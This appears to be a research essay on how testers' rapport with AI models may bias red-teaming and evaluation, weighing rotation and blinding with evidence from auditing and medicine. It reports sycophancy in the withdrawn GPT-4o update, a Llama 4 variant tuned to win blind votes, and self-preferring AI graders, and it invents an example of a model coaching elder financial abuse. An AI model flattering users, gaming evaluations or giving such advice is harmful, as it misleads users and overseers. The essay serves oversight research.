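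Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can be harder on people than moderating content, because red-teamers help create disturbing material as well as look at it, often by playing a racist or an abuser. Knowing that the other party is a machine doesn't fully protect them. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she answered wrongly. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real, and showed some stress even when they could communicate with her only by text. Anthropic's crowdworkers, however, felt positive about their red-teaming tasks.

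*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) measured the strain on 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans look down on these universities. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to insult people like them, and judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

| Measure | Change after red-teaming (standard deviations) | p |
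|---|---|---|
| Distress | +1.08 | < .001 |
| Negative feelings | +1.00 | < .001 |
| Awareness of stigma | +0.71 | .005 |
| Esteem for their own group | −0.47 | .049 |
| Positive feelings | no clear change | .708 |

The study had no comparison group, so part of the change could have come from doing any demanding task for 45 minutes. But the researchers had also excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so the effect on an unscreened group might be worse. Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling of shame. Although they found the work upsetting, 14 of the 20 participants said they would have liked more time, which suggests that distress does not always make testers give up early.

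These findings are about how testers feel, and how those feelings affect scores is guesswork. A tester who has just got a chatbot to disparage their own university may score the chatbot harshly out of anger. A tester on their thousandth violent story might go numb and give it a 2 where a newcomer would give it a 4. Within an hour, one of the Korean participants came to accept the insults passively.

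Numbness to bad replies would look the same in a company's records as leniency toward a model the tester likes. One way to tell them apart would be to have the same tester rate the severity of equally bad replies from a warm model and a cold one. Numbness should lower both ratings, but fondness should lower only the warm model's.

### An update that users liked and testers doubted

The best-documented case of a developer failing to catch a flattering model before release is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and then a longer review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

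The update combined several changes that had looked good individually. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal puts a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings put it 1.5 points above. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the flattering answer ends up 0.75 points behind (−0.9 + 0.15). If each signal has half the weight, it ends up 0.25 points ahead (−0.5 + 0.75), so training rewards flattery even though the ratings themselves haven't changed.

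Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its change in tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' vague doubts and the favourable results, and it decided to launch.

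The update had reached all users by Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI admitted that, besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

In this case, the testers who had talked to the model at length had doubts about it, and OpenAI overruled them because users approved. That is nearly the opposite of a charming model winning over its testers. The case supports the concern about raters, since users who give a thumbs-up are supplying training data. It doesn't support the concern about professional testers, but it can't rule it out either. The testers noticed a change in the model's manner without identifying it as sycophancy, and we can't know whether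 some of them missed it because they were enjoying the conversations. The only detailed account comes from OpenAI, which wrote it after a public embarrassment.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let users who volunteered try models early, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and user trials look good.

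Giving more weight to testers' impressions would be risky if rapport biases them. The promise to block launches limits this risk because it lets a tester's unease stop a model without letting a tester's enthusiasm approve one. If liking makes people report too little, taking their few complaints seriously is a sensible response, though it doesn't address the problems they leave unreported.

### People who miss a model

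Users can become attached enough to a model to grieve when a company changes it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In the first, in February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. In the second, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor.

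| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | about 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | about 15% |

People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The reaction was stronger among Replika's users, as expected for an app that sells intimacy, but users of a general-purpose assistant reacted this way too.

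"Attachment" may not be the right word for all of this. Subscribers who lose a feature they paid for have reason to be angry even if they never felt a bond with the software. The researchers looked for expressions of loss as well as general complaints, but De Freitas acknowledges that they measured people's language, not their clinical condition. People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are also likely to be its heaviest users.

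If overseers become attached in this way, they could be too harsh as well as too lenient. A tester who misses the old model may judge its replacement too harshly. Users whose ratings are used as training data may do the same. If many of those who miss a flattering model give its replacement a thumbs-down, their ratings could make the next model more flattering again. Blind votes between GPT-4o and GPT-5, discussed later, are one way to separate a preference for a model's answers from loyalty to its name.

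### Whether concern for a model is a bias

Lemoine would object to treating sympathy for a model as a possible source of error, saying that he was responding to a fact about LaMDA. The Prindle Institute points out that a being doesn't need flesh and blood to deserve moral concern, and that if LaMDA could feel pleasure and pain, this would matter morally. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a model can feel them. Dawkins's question about what more a machine could do is fair, and a tester who hesitates to torment something that might suffer isn't irrational.

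People often worry more about a model when it is charming. But a developer can make the same model friendly or curt by changing its instructions, so its manner is weak evidence of whether it can suffer. A tester who worries about the friendly version but not the curt one is responding to that manner. The red-teamer who felt uneasy about gibberish from an unfriendly model was not making this mistake, though the word "please" may have had a similar effect.

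Even if the concern is right and the model does have interests, that wouldn't justify under-reporting its faults. A prisoner seeking parole certainly has moral status. The forensic examiner who assesses him owes him courtesy and a fair hearing, but can't leave his threats against a former girlfriend out of the report to spare him suffering. She has interests too, and so do the people who will use a model after its release. If the model explains how to track down someone who has fled an abusive partner, that person is in the same danger whatever the model feels.

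A more difficult objection is that an honest report might hurt the model, because its developer could respond by retraining it or shutting it down. But that is a separate decision, and the people making it need to know what the model did. A tester who thinks retraining would be wrong can say so in the same report. A tester who hides the fault decides alone, for everyone the model might harm, that the model's interests come first.

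Concern for a model can reasonably change how people test it. A red team could stop repeating a distressing attack once it has enough evidence, or run it on fewer copies of the model. It might also decide that some attacks are too cruel to try, but it should then list them so that nobody mistakes the missing results for a pass.

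## Rotation and limits on contact

Lemoine had been talking to LaMDA for months when he began arguing on its behalf. A company could try to prevent this kind of attachment through *rotation*, which means replacing an overseer after a set time or amount of contact. Rotation ends the relationship before much fondness develops. It also gives overseers a reason to be candid, because a red-teamer who expects a successor to rerun the same tests next month won't want to omit a fault from the record. The successor may also look in places the first person ignored.

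Banks, accounting firms and nuclear regulators have used rotation for decades, so there is a good deal of field evidence on it, though none of it concerns AI.

### Auditors who return to a factory

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied auditors who check suppliers' factories for problems such as child labour, blocked fire exits and pay below the minimum wage. They used records of 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. They compared each factory with itself over time and adjusted for its number of previous audits, since factories tend to fix problems between visits.

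Teams with at least one auditor who had been to the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations (p = .03), about 6.2 instead of the average of 6.5. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending returning auditors to factories that had improved.

This effect is small, with a rough 95% interval from almost zero to about 7%. Who paid for the audit mattered more. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid instead of the buyer. But an auditor counted as returning after a single earlier visit, so familiarity could have a larger effect when the same auditor has come every month for three years.

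Short and colleagues couldn't tell why returning auditors reported less. They may have grown friendly with the managers, or rechecked the problems they found last time and overlooked new ones. Some may have taken bribes. Rotation could help with all three, but only the first is a bias from rapport. Returning auditors might also report less because they know the site better and raise fewer false alarms.

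### Loan officers who expect a successor

The best evidence that rotation makes people more candid comes from a large multinational bank in Argentina. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008), a working paper, studied the bank's loan officers, who lent to companies and gave each company a monthly risk rating from 1 (safest) to 5. The bank recommended that no officer keep a client for more than three years, so officers knew roughly when a colleague might take over.

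During the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic and less informative. At the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1, after adjusting for other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

The officers who ended up keeping their clients also became more candid in the third year, so the prospect of a successor was enough to have this effect. The companies themselves don't seem to have changed, because a computer-generated rating based on their accounts and repayment history showed no such pattern.

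The officers had career reasons to hide bad news. Those who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer companies. But if a successor exposed the problem, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times greater. Rotation made no difference to the oldest quarter of officers, perhaps because they already had established reputations.

So the officers were protecting themselves, and the study isn't evidence about liking. Some overseers are in a similar position. An auditor who approved a model in March will be embarrassed to find in June that it had a serious fault all along. A red-teamer has less to hide, because red-teamers usually get credit for finding faults.

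A successor must also be able to prove that something was wrong. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, point out that when a job depends on information nobody can verify, managers can't tell whether to blame the old employee or the new one. Both can then get away with doing less.

A tester's sense that a model was being evasive is harder to verify than a saved conversation, so testers facing rotation should save their prompts and the model's replies, including those from failed attacks. The developer would also need to keep the old model running, because a new tester who can test only its replacement can't show that anyone missed a fault in the original.

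### Accountants and the fresh look

Company auditing has the most research on rotation, and the results conflict. Regulators can require a company to change either the accountant in charge of its audit (the *audit partner*) or the whole audit firm. The European Union requires both, generally after seven years for the partner and ten for the firm, though countries can vary these limits.

*Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) examined 6,103 annual audits of companies in 29 European countries. Auditors there must publish the issues they considered most significant. These issues changed considerably when a new firm took over, but only slightly when a new partner from the same firm did. One possible reason is that firms standardise their audits, so a new partner inherits the old checklist and much of the old team.

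However, a different list of issues isn't necessarily a better one. In *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2021) measured audit quality using companies' reported earnings in Italy, which also requires rotation of both audit partners and audit firms. They found that changing the partner seemed to improve quality and changing the firm added nothing.

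The American evidence for rotation is less encouraging. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied a large set of US public companies from 2008 to 2014. On average, they found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner brought a useful fresh perspective. They also found that audit firms had incoming partners shadow outgoing ones, which may help the newcomer learn the job but could also pass on the old partner's assumptions.

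Some studies found evidence that rotation harmed financial reporting. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues) found lower-quality financial reporting in a new partner's first two years. US partners must rotate every five years, so those two years could be 40% of a partner's time with a client. *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2020) found limited evidence that a company's accounts were more likely to contain a serious error after a mandatory change of partner, particularly when the audit firm was also fairly new to the company.

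These studies have to infer audit quality from things like later corrections, so an audit that missed an error counts as good if nobody ever discovers the error. It is therefore hard to say which result is right. But if long relationships severely damaged audits, the American studies should probably have found some benefit from ending them.

### The Gujarat experiment

None of this research assigned auditors at random, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors often charged less than the measurements would have cost to take, so some probably never took them. Many auditors reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher.

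In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly put 233 of 473 factories into a reformed audit system for two years. The researchers randomly assigned these factories auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Outside experts repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits. In the second year, the auditors also got a bonus for accuracy.

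Auditors in the reformed system reported much more accurately, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. This is strong evidence that the reforms worked as a package. But every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment contributed. Perhaps the repeat visits caused nearly all of the improvement, because auditors were afraid of getting caught. Separating the effects of the three original changes would take eight groups of factories, one for each combination, and including the bonus would take sixteen.

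The experiment didn't test rotation either. Random assignment could break up a friendly relationship between an auditor and a factory, but it also took away the factory's power to fire an honest auditor. Duflo and colleagues were mainly concerned with that power. An AI company that picks and pays its own outside auditors has the same power, and would keep it if it replaced one friendly auditor with another of its choosing.

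### A limit at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried for more than 40 years to set a limit on contact between its inspectors and the staff of the plants they inspect. It stations *resident inspectors* full time at nuclear power plants, and they usually live nearby. Congress worried early on that inspectors would lose their objectivity if they saw the plant's staff every day. The table combines the history in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) with the latest change, from *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). The last column assumes that an inspector stays for the maximum time and needs two years to learn the plant, the upper end of the one to two years that government auditors estimated in 1983.

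| Period | Longest normal stay | Share of the stay after learning the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1981 | 3 years | 33% |
| 1981 to 1984 | 5 years | 60% |
| 1984 to 1988 | No fixed limit | – |
| 1988 to 1997 | 5 years | 60% |
| 1997 to 2025 | 7 years | 71% |
| Since September 2025 | 10 years | 80% |

Extending the limit from three years to five made much better use of inspectors' expertise. Extending it from seven to ten adds only nine points, and expertise wasn't the main reason for that change. Hanson (2025), a commissioner at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the agency was struggling to fill the posts, partly because inspectors had to move house at least every seven years.

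The limit may help inspectors stay objective, but there is little evidence either way. Callan wrote that the five-year limit appeared to have helped, but his figures covered inspectors' experience and departures, not their objectivity. In 2025 the NRC's staff argued that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity from longer stays, according to the agency's inspector general (NRC OIG, 2025). The inspector general had criticised the NRC for issuing inconsistent guidance on the limit, which could damage public confidence even if no inspector had become biased.

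The NRC also limits familiarity by discouraging resident inspectors from attending social events with plant employees and requiring them to disclose existing relationships (NRC, *Resident Inspector Program*, 2022). At nuclear fuel facilities, inspectors must spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and a new inspector typically overlaps with the old one for about three months (NRC, 2026).

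AI testers can switch to another model without moving home, so the main reason for the NRC's latest extension doesn't apply to them. But they do need time to learn a new model's weaknesses, which is still a reason for longer assignments.

### What to rotate in AI

A company could rotate the conversation, the model or the person.

Starting a new conversation is easiest, but the tester still remembers the old one. A strict limit on length would hide faults that appear only after many messages. A colleague could instead take over a saved conversation at its twentieth message. The colleague would have all of the model's earlier replies without having spent an hour building rapport with it, though reading the transcript might have some effect.

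Developers often replace their models, but this may not serve as rotation, because a new model may have much the same manner as the last one from the same company. Dawkins soon became as friendly with Claudius as he had been with Claudia, and a tester could similarly transfer their affection to the next version. Memory across sessions can also prolong a relationship by letting a model refer to earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that memory didn't make a model more appealing over four weeks, so switching it off may achieve little. But doing so hardly inconveniences testers, except when they need to test memory itself.

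The remaining option is to rotate the person, who would have to move to a different family of models to get away from a familiar manner. An evaluator that works with several developers could arrange this fairly easily. A developer that makes only one family could move people to other work for a while. Replacing one person at a time may not change much if the rest of the team keeps using the same prompts and checklists, as seems to happen when an audit firm changes only the partner.

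The nuclear limits are a poor guide to how long a tester should stay. In experiments by Kirk and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues, people's attachment or closeness to a model grew within days or weeks. But neither experiment showed that this made people worse at finding faults, so there is no good basis yet for choosing a limit of one month or one year.

If a company rotates testers, the best time is probably the release of a new model, because some of what the old testers know is about to go out of date anyway. The incoming testers should first spend a few days on the old model, so that the outgoing testers know someone may find what they left out.

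A company could also copy the NRC's limits on socialising by asking testers to use another developer's model for their own coding or personal advice. This would reduce their attachment to the model they test, but they would lose an easy way to learn how it behaves.

It isn't clear whether any AI developer or evaluator already rotates staff to prevent attachment.

### When a newcomer is worth the loss of skill

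The case for rotation depends on how lenient experienced testers become and how much less skilled newcomers are. In the earlier example of 50 harmful and 50 harmless transcripts, suppose an experienced judge has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5, and a newcomer has 1.0 and no bias. The second row of the table assumes that the experienced judge makes 4% fewer reports because of familiarity, as the factory auditors did.

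| Judge | Harmful transcripts missed (of 50) | Harmless transcripts reported (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, no bias | 11 | 11 |
| Experienced, 4% fewer reports | 12 | 10 |
| Experienced, 15% fewer reports | 15 | 8 |
| Experienced, very lenient | 20 | 5 |
| Newcomer, no bias | 15 | 15 |

If the experienced judge's bias is as small as the one in the factories, the company should keep that judge. The judge would miss as many harmful transcripts as the newcomer only if bias reduced the judge's reports by about 15%, and would even then raise fewer false alarms. Rotation reduces the number of missed transcripts only if the bias is larger than that or the newcomer is nearly as skilled.

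The figure for the newcomer's skill is invented, and the example covers only reading finished transcripts. In live testing, a newcomer might not know which cover stories work on a particular model, but might try one that nobody else had thought of. By replacing part of a team at a time, a company could keep some of the team's knowledge of the model and still get some new ideas.

A good handover would make rotation easier, but it could also pass on the old tester's leniency. If the outgoing tester says that the model is basically well-meaning, the newcomer may start out with the same bias. It would be safer to hand over the list of attacks and the saved conversations first, and let the newcomer form a view before hearing anyone else's opinion of the model.

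## Blinding the judge to the model's name, manner and history

*Blinding* means withholding information that could bias a judge. With AI, that information can be the model's name, its manner or its past conversations, and hiding one of these doesn't hide the others. For example, someone new to a model may already have an opinion of it because of the company that made it, and may come to like it within a few cheerful messages.

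| What the company hides | Source of liking this removes | What can still sway the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name | Loyalty to a model or company, and its reputation | A friendly or familiar manner |
| The model's manner | Warmth in the answers | The name, and any earlier contact |
| Direct contact with the model | Rapport from the conversation being scored | The name, and warmth in the transcript |

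### Hiding the name

To hide a model's name, a company has to remove it from the screen, the file names and the answers, since chatbots sometimes mention who made them. It should then mix answers from several models in random order. If it labels the models with codes, it should change the codes between batches so that judges don't learn to associate a code with a trait such as humor. Afterwards, it can ask judges to guess which model wrote each answer, to check whether the blinding worked. These steps don't help a red team that has only one unreleased model to test, because everyone knows which model they are testing.

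Peer review provides good evidence that knowing who wrote something affects how people judge it. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a computer science conference in which two reviewers of each paper could see who had written it and two could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. Multiplying the odds by 2.10 would raise a 50% chance of a positive review to 68%.

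Reviewers had some choice over which papers they read, so the two groups weren't perfectly comparable. Tomkins and colleagues also describe an experiment by Okike and colleagues that avoids this problem. Okike's team sent reviewers for an orthopaedics journal an invented paper, supposedly by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Reviewers who saw these names were significantly more favourable than those who didn't.

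This isn't necessarily bias from liking, since a reviewer can reasonably expect good work from a distinguished surgeon. A model's record is evidence too, but a company can take it into account after the scores are in, when everyone can see how much weight it gets.

Judges may also recognise a model despite the blinding. Tomkins and colleagues cite research showing that software can identify who wrote 40–50% of anonymous papers, and that it gets about 80% right for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. People who use the same few chatbots every day may recognise them just as easily.

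### Blinded assessors in medicine

In a clinical trial, the person who decides whether a wound has healed may know which treatment the patient received. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues collected 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, mostly in the same patients (*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, 2012). On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's odds ratio by 36%.

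Suppose half of the untreated patients in a trial fail to heal, and blinded assessors find that 40% of the treated patients also fail to heal. With a bias of this size, unblinded assessors would report about 30% instead of 40%.

The unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than the blinded ones among patients who got the new treatment, and 18% fewer among the other patients. They may have been lenient when assessing all the patients, and especially those who got the treatment they hoped would work. But the two sets of assessors sometimes used different methods, such as one looking at a wound directly and the other at a photograph, which could explain part of the gap.

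In the typical trial, changing the verdict on only 3% of patients would have removed this bias. A company that checks whether its overseers mostly agree with a blinded colleague could therefore miss a bias that matters.

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), a much larger study known as MetaBLIND, found no such effect. Of its 1,153 trials, 397 were relevant to blinding the assessors of subjective outcomes. In those, the odds ratios from unblinded trials were 1.01 times those from blinded ones (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no bias. The 2012 study's figure was 0.64.

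The conflict probably arises because MetaBLIND compared trials that used blinding with different trials that didn't. Moustgaard and colleagues note that trials run under everyday conditions might be less likely to use blinding and might also show smaller benefits, a combination that could hide a bias. The 2012 study avoided this problem by comparing two judgements within each trial. However, few trials use two sets of assessors, so its 21 trials may not be typical.

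Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues reviewed 47 studies in *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023). When they pooled the comparisons within trials, unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by 14%, with an interval of 8% to 19%. They had moderate confidence in this result and less in the comparisons between trials. So unblinded assessors are probably biased, but by less than the 36% in the earlier study. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that trials keep using blinding.

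These assessors were judging a treatment, and hoping a treatment works is different from liking a chatbot. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no significant link between the bias and how involved the assessor was in the trial (p = .60), though 21 trials are too few to rule one out.

Reporting side effects is closer to an overseer's work than judging healing is, because both involve reporting harm. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* examined 858 trials and found that blinding the assessors made no difference to the estimates of harm. But odds ratios for harm were about a third lower in trials that didn't blind the patients or the staff who treated them. This study also compared different trials, so it has the same weakness as MetaBLIND. If the pattern is real and carries over to AI, blinding the person who talks to the model may matter more than blinding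 the person who scores the transcript. It is also harder, because a tester can't avoid noticing the model's manner.

### What voters on a leaderboard can still see

Chatbot Arena, a public voting site later called LMArena and now Arena, hides models' names from its judges. Visitors ask a question, see two unlabelled answers and vote for the one they prefer. The site had collected more than 3.5 million votes by September 2025, according to Contrary Research.

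Hiding the names doesn't stop voters from rewarding style. To adjust for this, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to the Bradley-Terry formula, which the site uses to turn votes into a ranking:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Each β is a model's strength, z is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is how strongly voters favour length. The software finds the values of β and γ that best fit all the votes, then ranks the models by β alone.

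LMSYS measured the difference in length as a share of the two answers' combined length, then put it on a standard scale. An answer of 40 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) therefore counts as much longer than one of 20, but an answer of 520 counts as only slightly longer than one of 500. The full formula has similar terms for headers, bold text and lists.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. Suppose a wordy model beats a terse one in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41 in the formula. If the wordy model's answers are one unit longer on the standard scale, length accounts for 0.25 of that gap. If the answers were equally long, the gap would be 0.16 and the wordy model would win only about 54% of votes.

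Style control changed some rankings considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from sixth place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from sixth to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* applied the same method to tone. It used an AI model to sort answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers, which were extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But this figure doesn't account for which model wrote each answer, and the models that gave more cheerful answers may also have been better.

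In the full analysis, tone mattered much less than length. The coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral tone and 0.238 for length. Emojis made almost no difference. Before LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the gap between very positive and neutral tones was about 60% larger, so part of the apparent preference for cheerfulness is a preference for long, well-formatted answers.

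Voters preferred very negative answers to neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because, as Arena suggests, some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

Style control can also remove real merit. An answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, and the formula adjusts for length whether the extra words are useful explanation or padding. Style control corrects only the ranking. If a warm but wrong answer wins a vote, that vote stays in the data, and a company that trains a model on the raw votes will still reward the warmth.

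### Llama 4 and the votes on GPT-4o

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental reached second place on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that people who tried the public version noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies that voters had seen.

LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, changed its rules and added the public version. That version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules hadn't specifically forbidden customised models and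 that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

Hiding the name did not protect voters from a model designed to please them. The experimental version fell in the rankings when LMArena adjusted for style and tone, so its manner had probably raised its ranking. But the two versions may have differed in other ways, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of manner.

Developers can still exploit voters' tastes within the rules, because Arena's April 2026 policy lets them test several variants of a model before making it public. A developer that enters ten variants and releases the most popular one is selecting for whatever voters like, including charm.

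Blind votes are more useful for testing whether people are loyal to a name. In August 2025, when many users were demanding GPT-4o back, a website let people choose between unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Someone who had demanded GPT-4o but kept choosing GPT-5's answers might have been attached to the name, or to something that doesn't appear in single answers, like months of shared jokes.

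The results people posted online were mixed. They can't show what users in general preferred, because the voters were self-selected. GPT-4o's keenest fans might have been especially likely to vote, and might also have recognised its style.

### AI graders that favour their own answers

Experimenters can easily show an AI grader the same answers with and without model names. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one.

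The researchers measured self-preference by comparing the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did.

The researchers then repeated the test on 200 of the questions with the names showing. Self-preference fell from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding the names had not reduced the bias and may have made it slightly worse.

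Ansari and colleagues suspect that the graders were responding to things like style, formatting and habits of reasoning. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary any of these. A model might also prefer its own answer because of the medical content. If its training has taught it to favour a certain drug, it will probably give a high rank to an answer that recommends the drug, whatever its style. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style would remove a preference for style, but it wouldn't correct a medical mistake that the grader shares with the answer.

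In a smaller study, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), three older models judged 30 blog posts, sometimes with labels that named the wrong model as the writer. The labels shifted votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points and quality scores by up to 12. Posts labelled "Claude" tended to do better and posts labelled "Gemini" worse, whichever model had written them.

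Neither study tested people. A human overseer can be loyal to a model they have used for a year, so names could matter more to people than they did to the graders in the medical study.

### Rewriting answers in a neutral tone

To hide a model's manner, a person or another AI model must edit its answers. The editor removes greetings, compliments, emojis and expressions of feeling, but keeps every claim, number, warning and refusal, along with words of doubt such as "may". Blunt answers should go through the same process, because otherwise judges could tell which ones had needed editing. A second person then checks each rewrite against the original, and the company keeps both versions.

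The indirect evidence that rewriting answers in a neutral tone could help is mixed. Yazan and colleagues found weak evidence that people accept fewer wrong answers when the tone is neutral, but Cheng and colleagues found no overall effect of tone on ratings. No one seems to have tested neutral rewriting with professional overseers.

A rewrite can also introduce errors. If the editor shortens "this may be safe with alcohol" to "this is safe with alcohol", the judge will blame the model for a mistake it didn't make. Spot checks may miss these errors. If one rewrite in 100 changes the meaning, a random sample of 50 will contain none about 60% of the time.

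Raters may also give a model undeserved credit for a flat tone, as Scott-Sharoni's experiments suggested. And to judge some faults, auditors need to see the model's manner. If the flattery has been removed from its answers, for example, they can't tell whether it flatters distressed users.

### Giving the scoring to someone who never spoke to the model

Psychotherapy trials have a similar problem to red-teaming, because patient and therapist both know which treatment they are using. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed 52 recent trials to see how they kept assessors blind. Of the 44 that used blinded assessors, only 27 explained how. They asked patients not to mention their treatment, kept assessors away from therapists and replaced assessors who found out. Two trials recorded the assessment interviews, so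 that if an assessor found out, staff could edit out the clues and have someone else rate the recording.

An AI company could similarly have the tester save the whole conversation, including failed attempts, and give it to the scorer without a score or an opinion of the model. The tester should still supply facts the scorer needs, such as that the crime novel was a cover story. The two would not discuss the conversation until the scorer had finished.

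The company could also ask scorers to guess which model they were reading. But O'Keeffe warns that guesses can reflect hunches about which treatment works. A scorer who thinks Claude is safe may guess "Claude" after every safe answer. If Claude really is safer, the scorer will often be right without having recognised the model.

Evidence from cancer trials is mixed on whether a more distant judge helps. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* describes three studies of whether investigators at the treating hospitals overestimated how often tumours responded. One found an overestimate of 17.5%, and the other two found no evidence of overestimation.

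The main drawback is that a scorer can't ask the model anything. If the model gives half of a dangerous recipe and the tester changes the subject, the scorer can't find out whether it would have given the rest. The scorer can partly solve this by writing a follow-up question for someone else to put to the model from that point in the saved conversation.

### One conversation and three people

Suppose a red-teamer plays a man who wants his mother, who has dementia, to sign away her savings. After half an hour of sympathy, the model tells him she is lucky to have him. It advises him to ask her in the evening, when she is tired, and to say the form is for the gas bill. It also advises him not to involve his sister, because she has enough to worry about.

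An editor then cuts the compliment and keeps the advice about the evening and the gas bill. The editor also cuts the remark about the sister, mistaking it for more sympathy. That remark was some of the most harmful advice in the reply, because it keeps away the person most likely to protect the mother.

A third person, who has never spoken to the model, scores both versions for harm from 0 to 5. They read one version now and the other a week later, mixed in with other transcripts, so they are less likely to remember their first score. They read the original first for half of the conversations and second for the rest. In this case, the scorer gives the original a 4 and the neutral version a 3.

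The team does this for 40 conversations, with these invented results:

| Conversations | Scorer's average for the original | Scorer's average for the neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| 30 in which the editor cut only pleasantries | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 in which the editor also cut something harmful | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| All 40 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

In the 30 conversations with clean edits, the same advice scored 0.8 points higher without the pleasantries, which suggests that warmth had made the scorer lenient. In the other ten, the rewrite hid part of the harm. The overall difference of 0.5 points mixes the two effects, so the team has to check the edits before interpreting the scores.

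Suppose the red-teamer had also scored the original conversations, with an average of 2.4. The scorer's average for the same text was 2.9. Rapport could explain the difference, but the scorer might also be stricter than the red-teamer. The team could test this by having the two swap roles for another 40 conversations. If whoever talked to the model gives the lower scores both times, strictness alone can't explain the difference.

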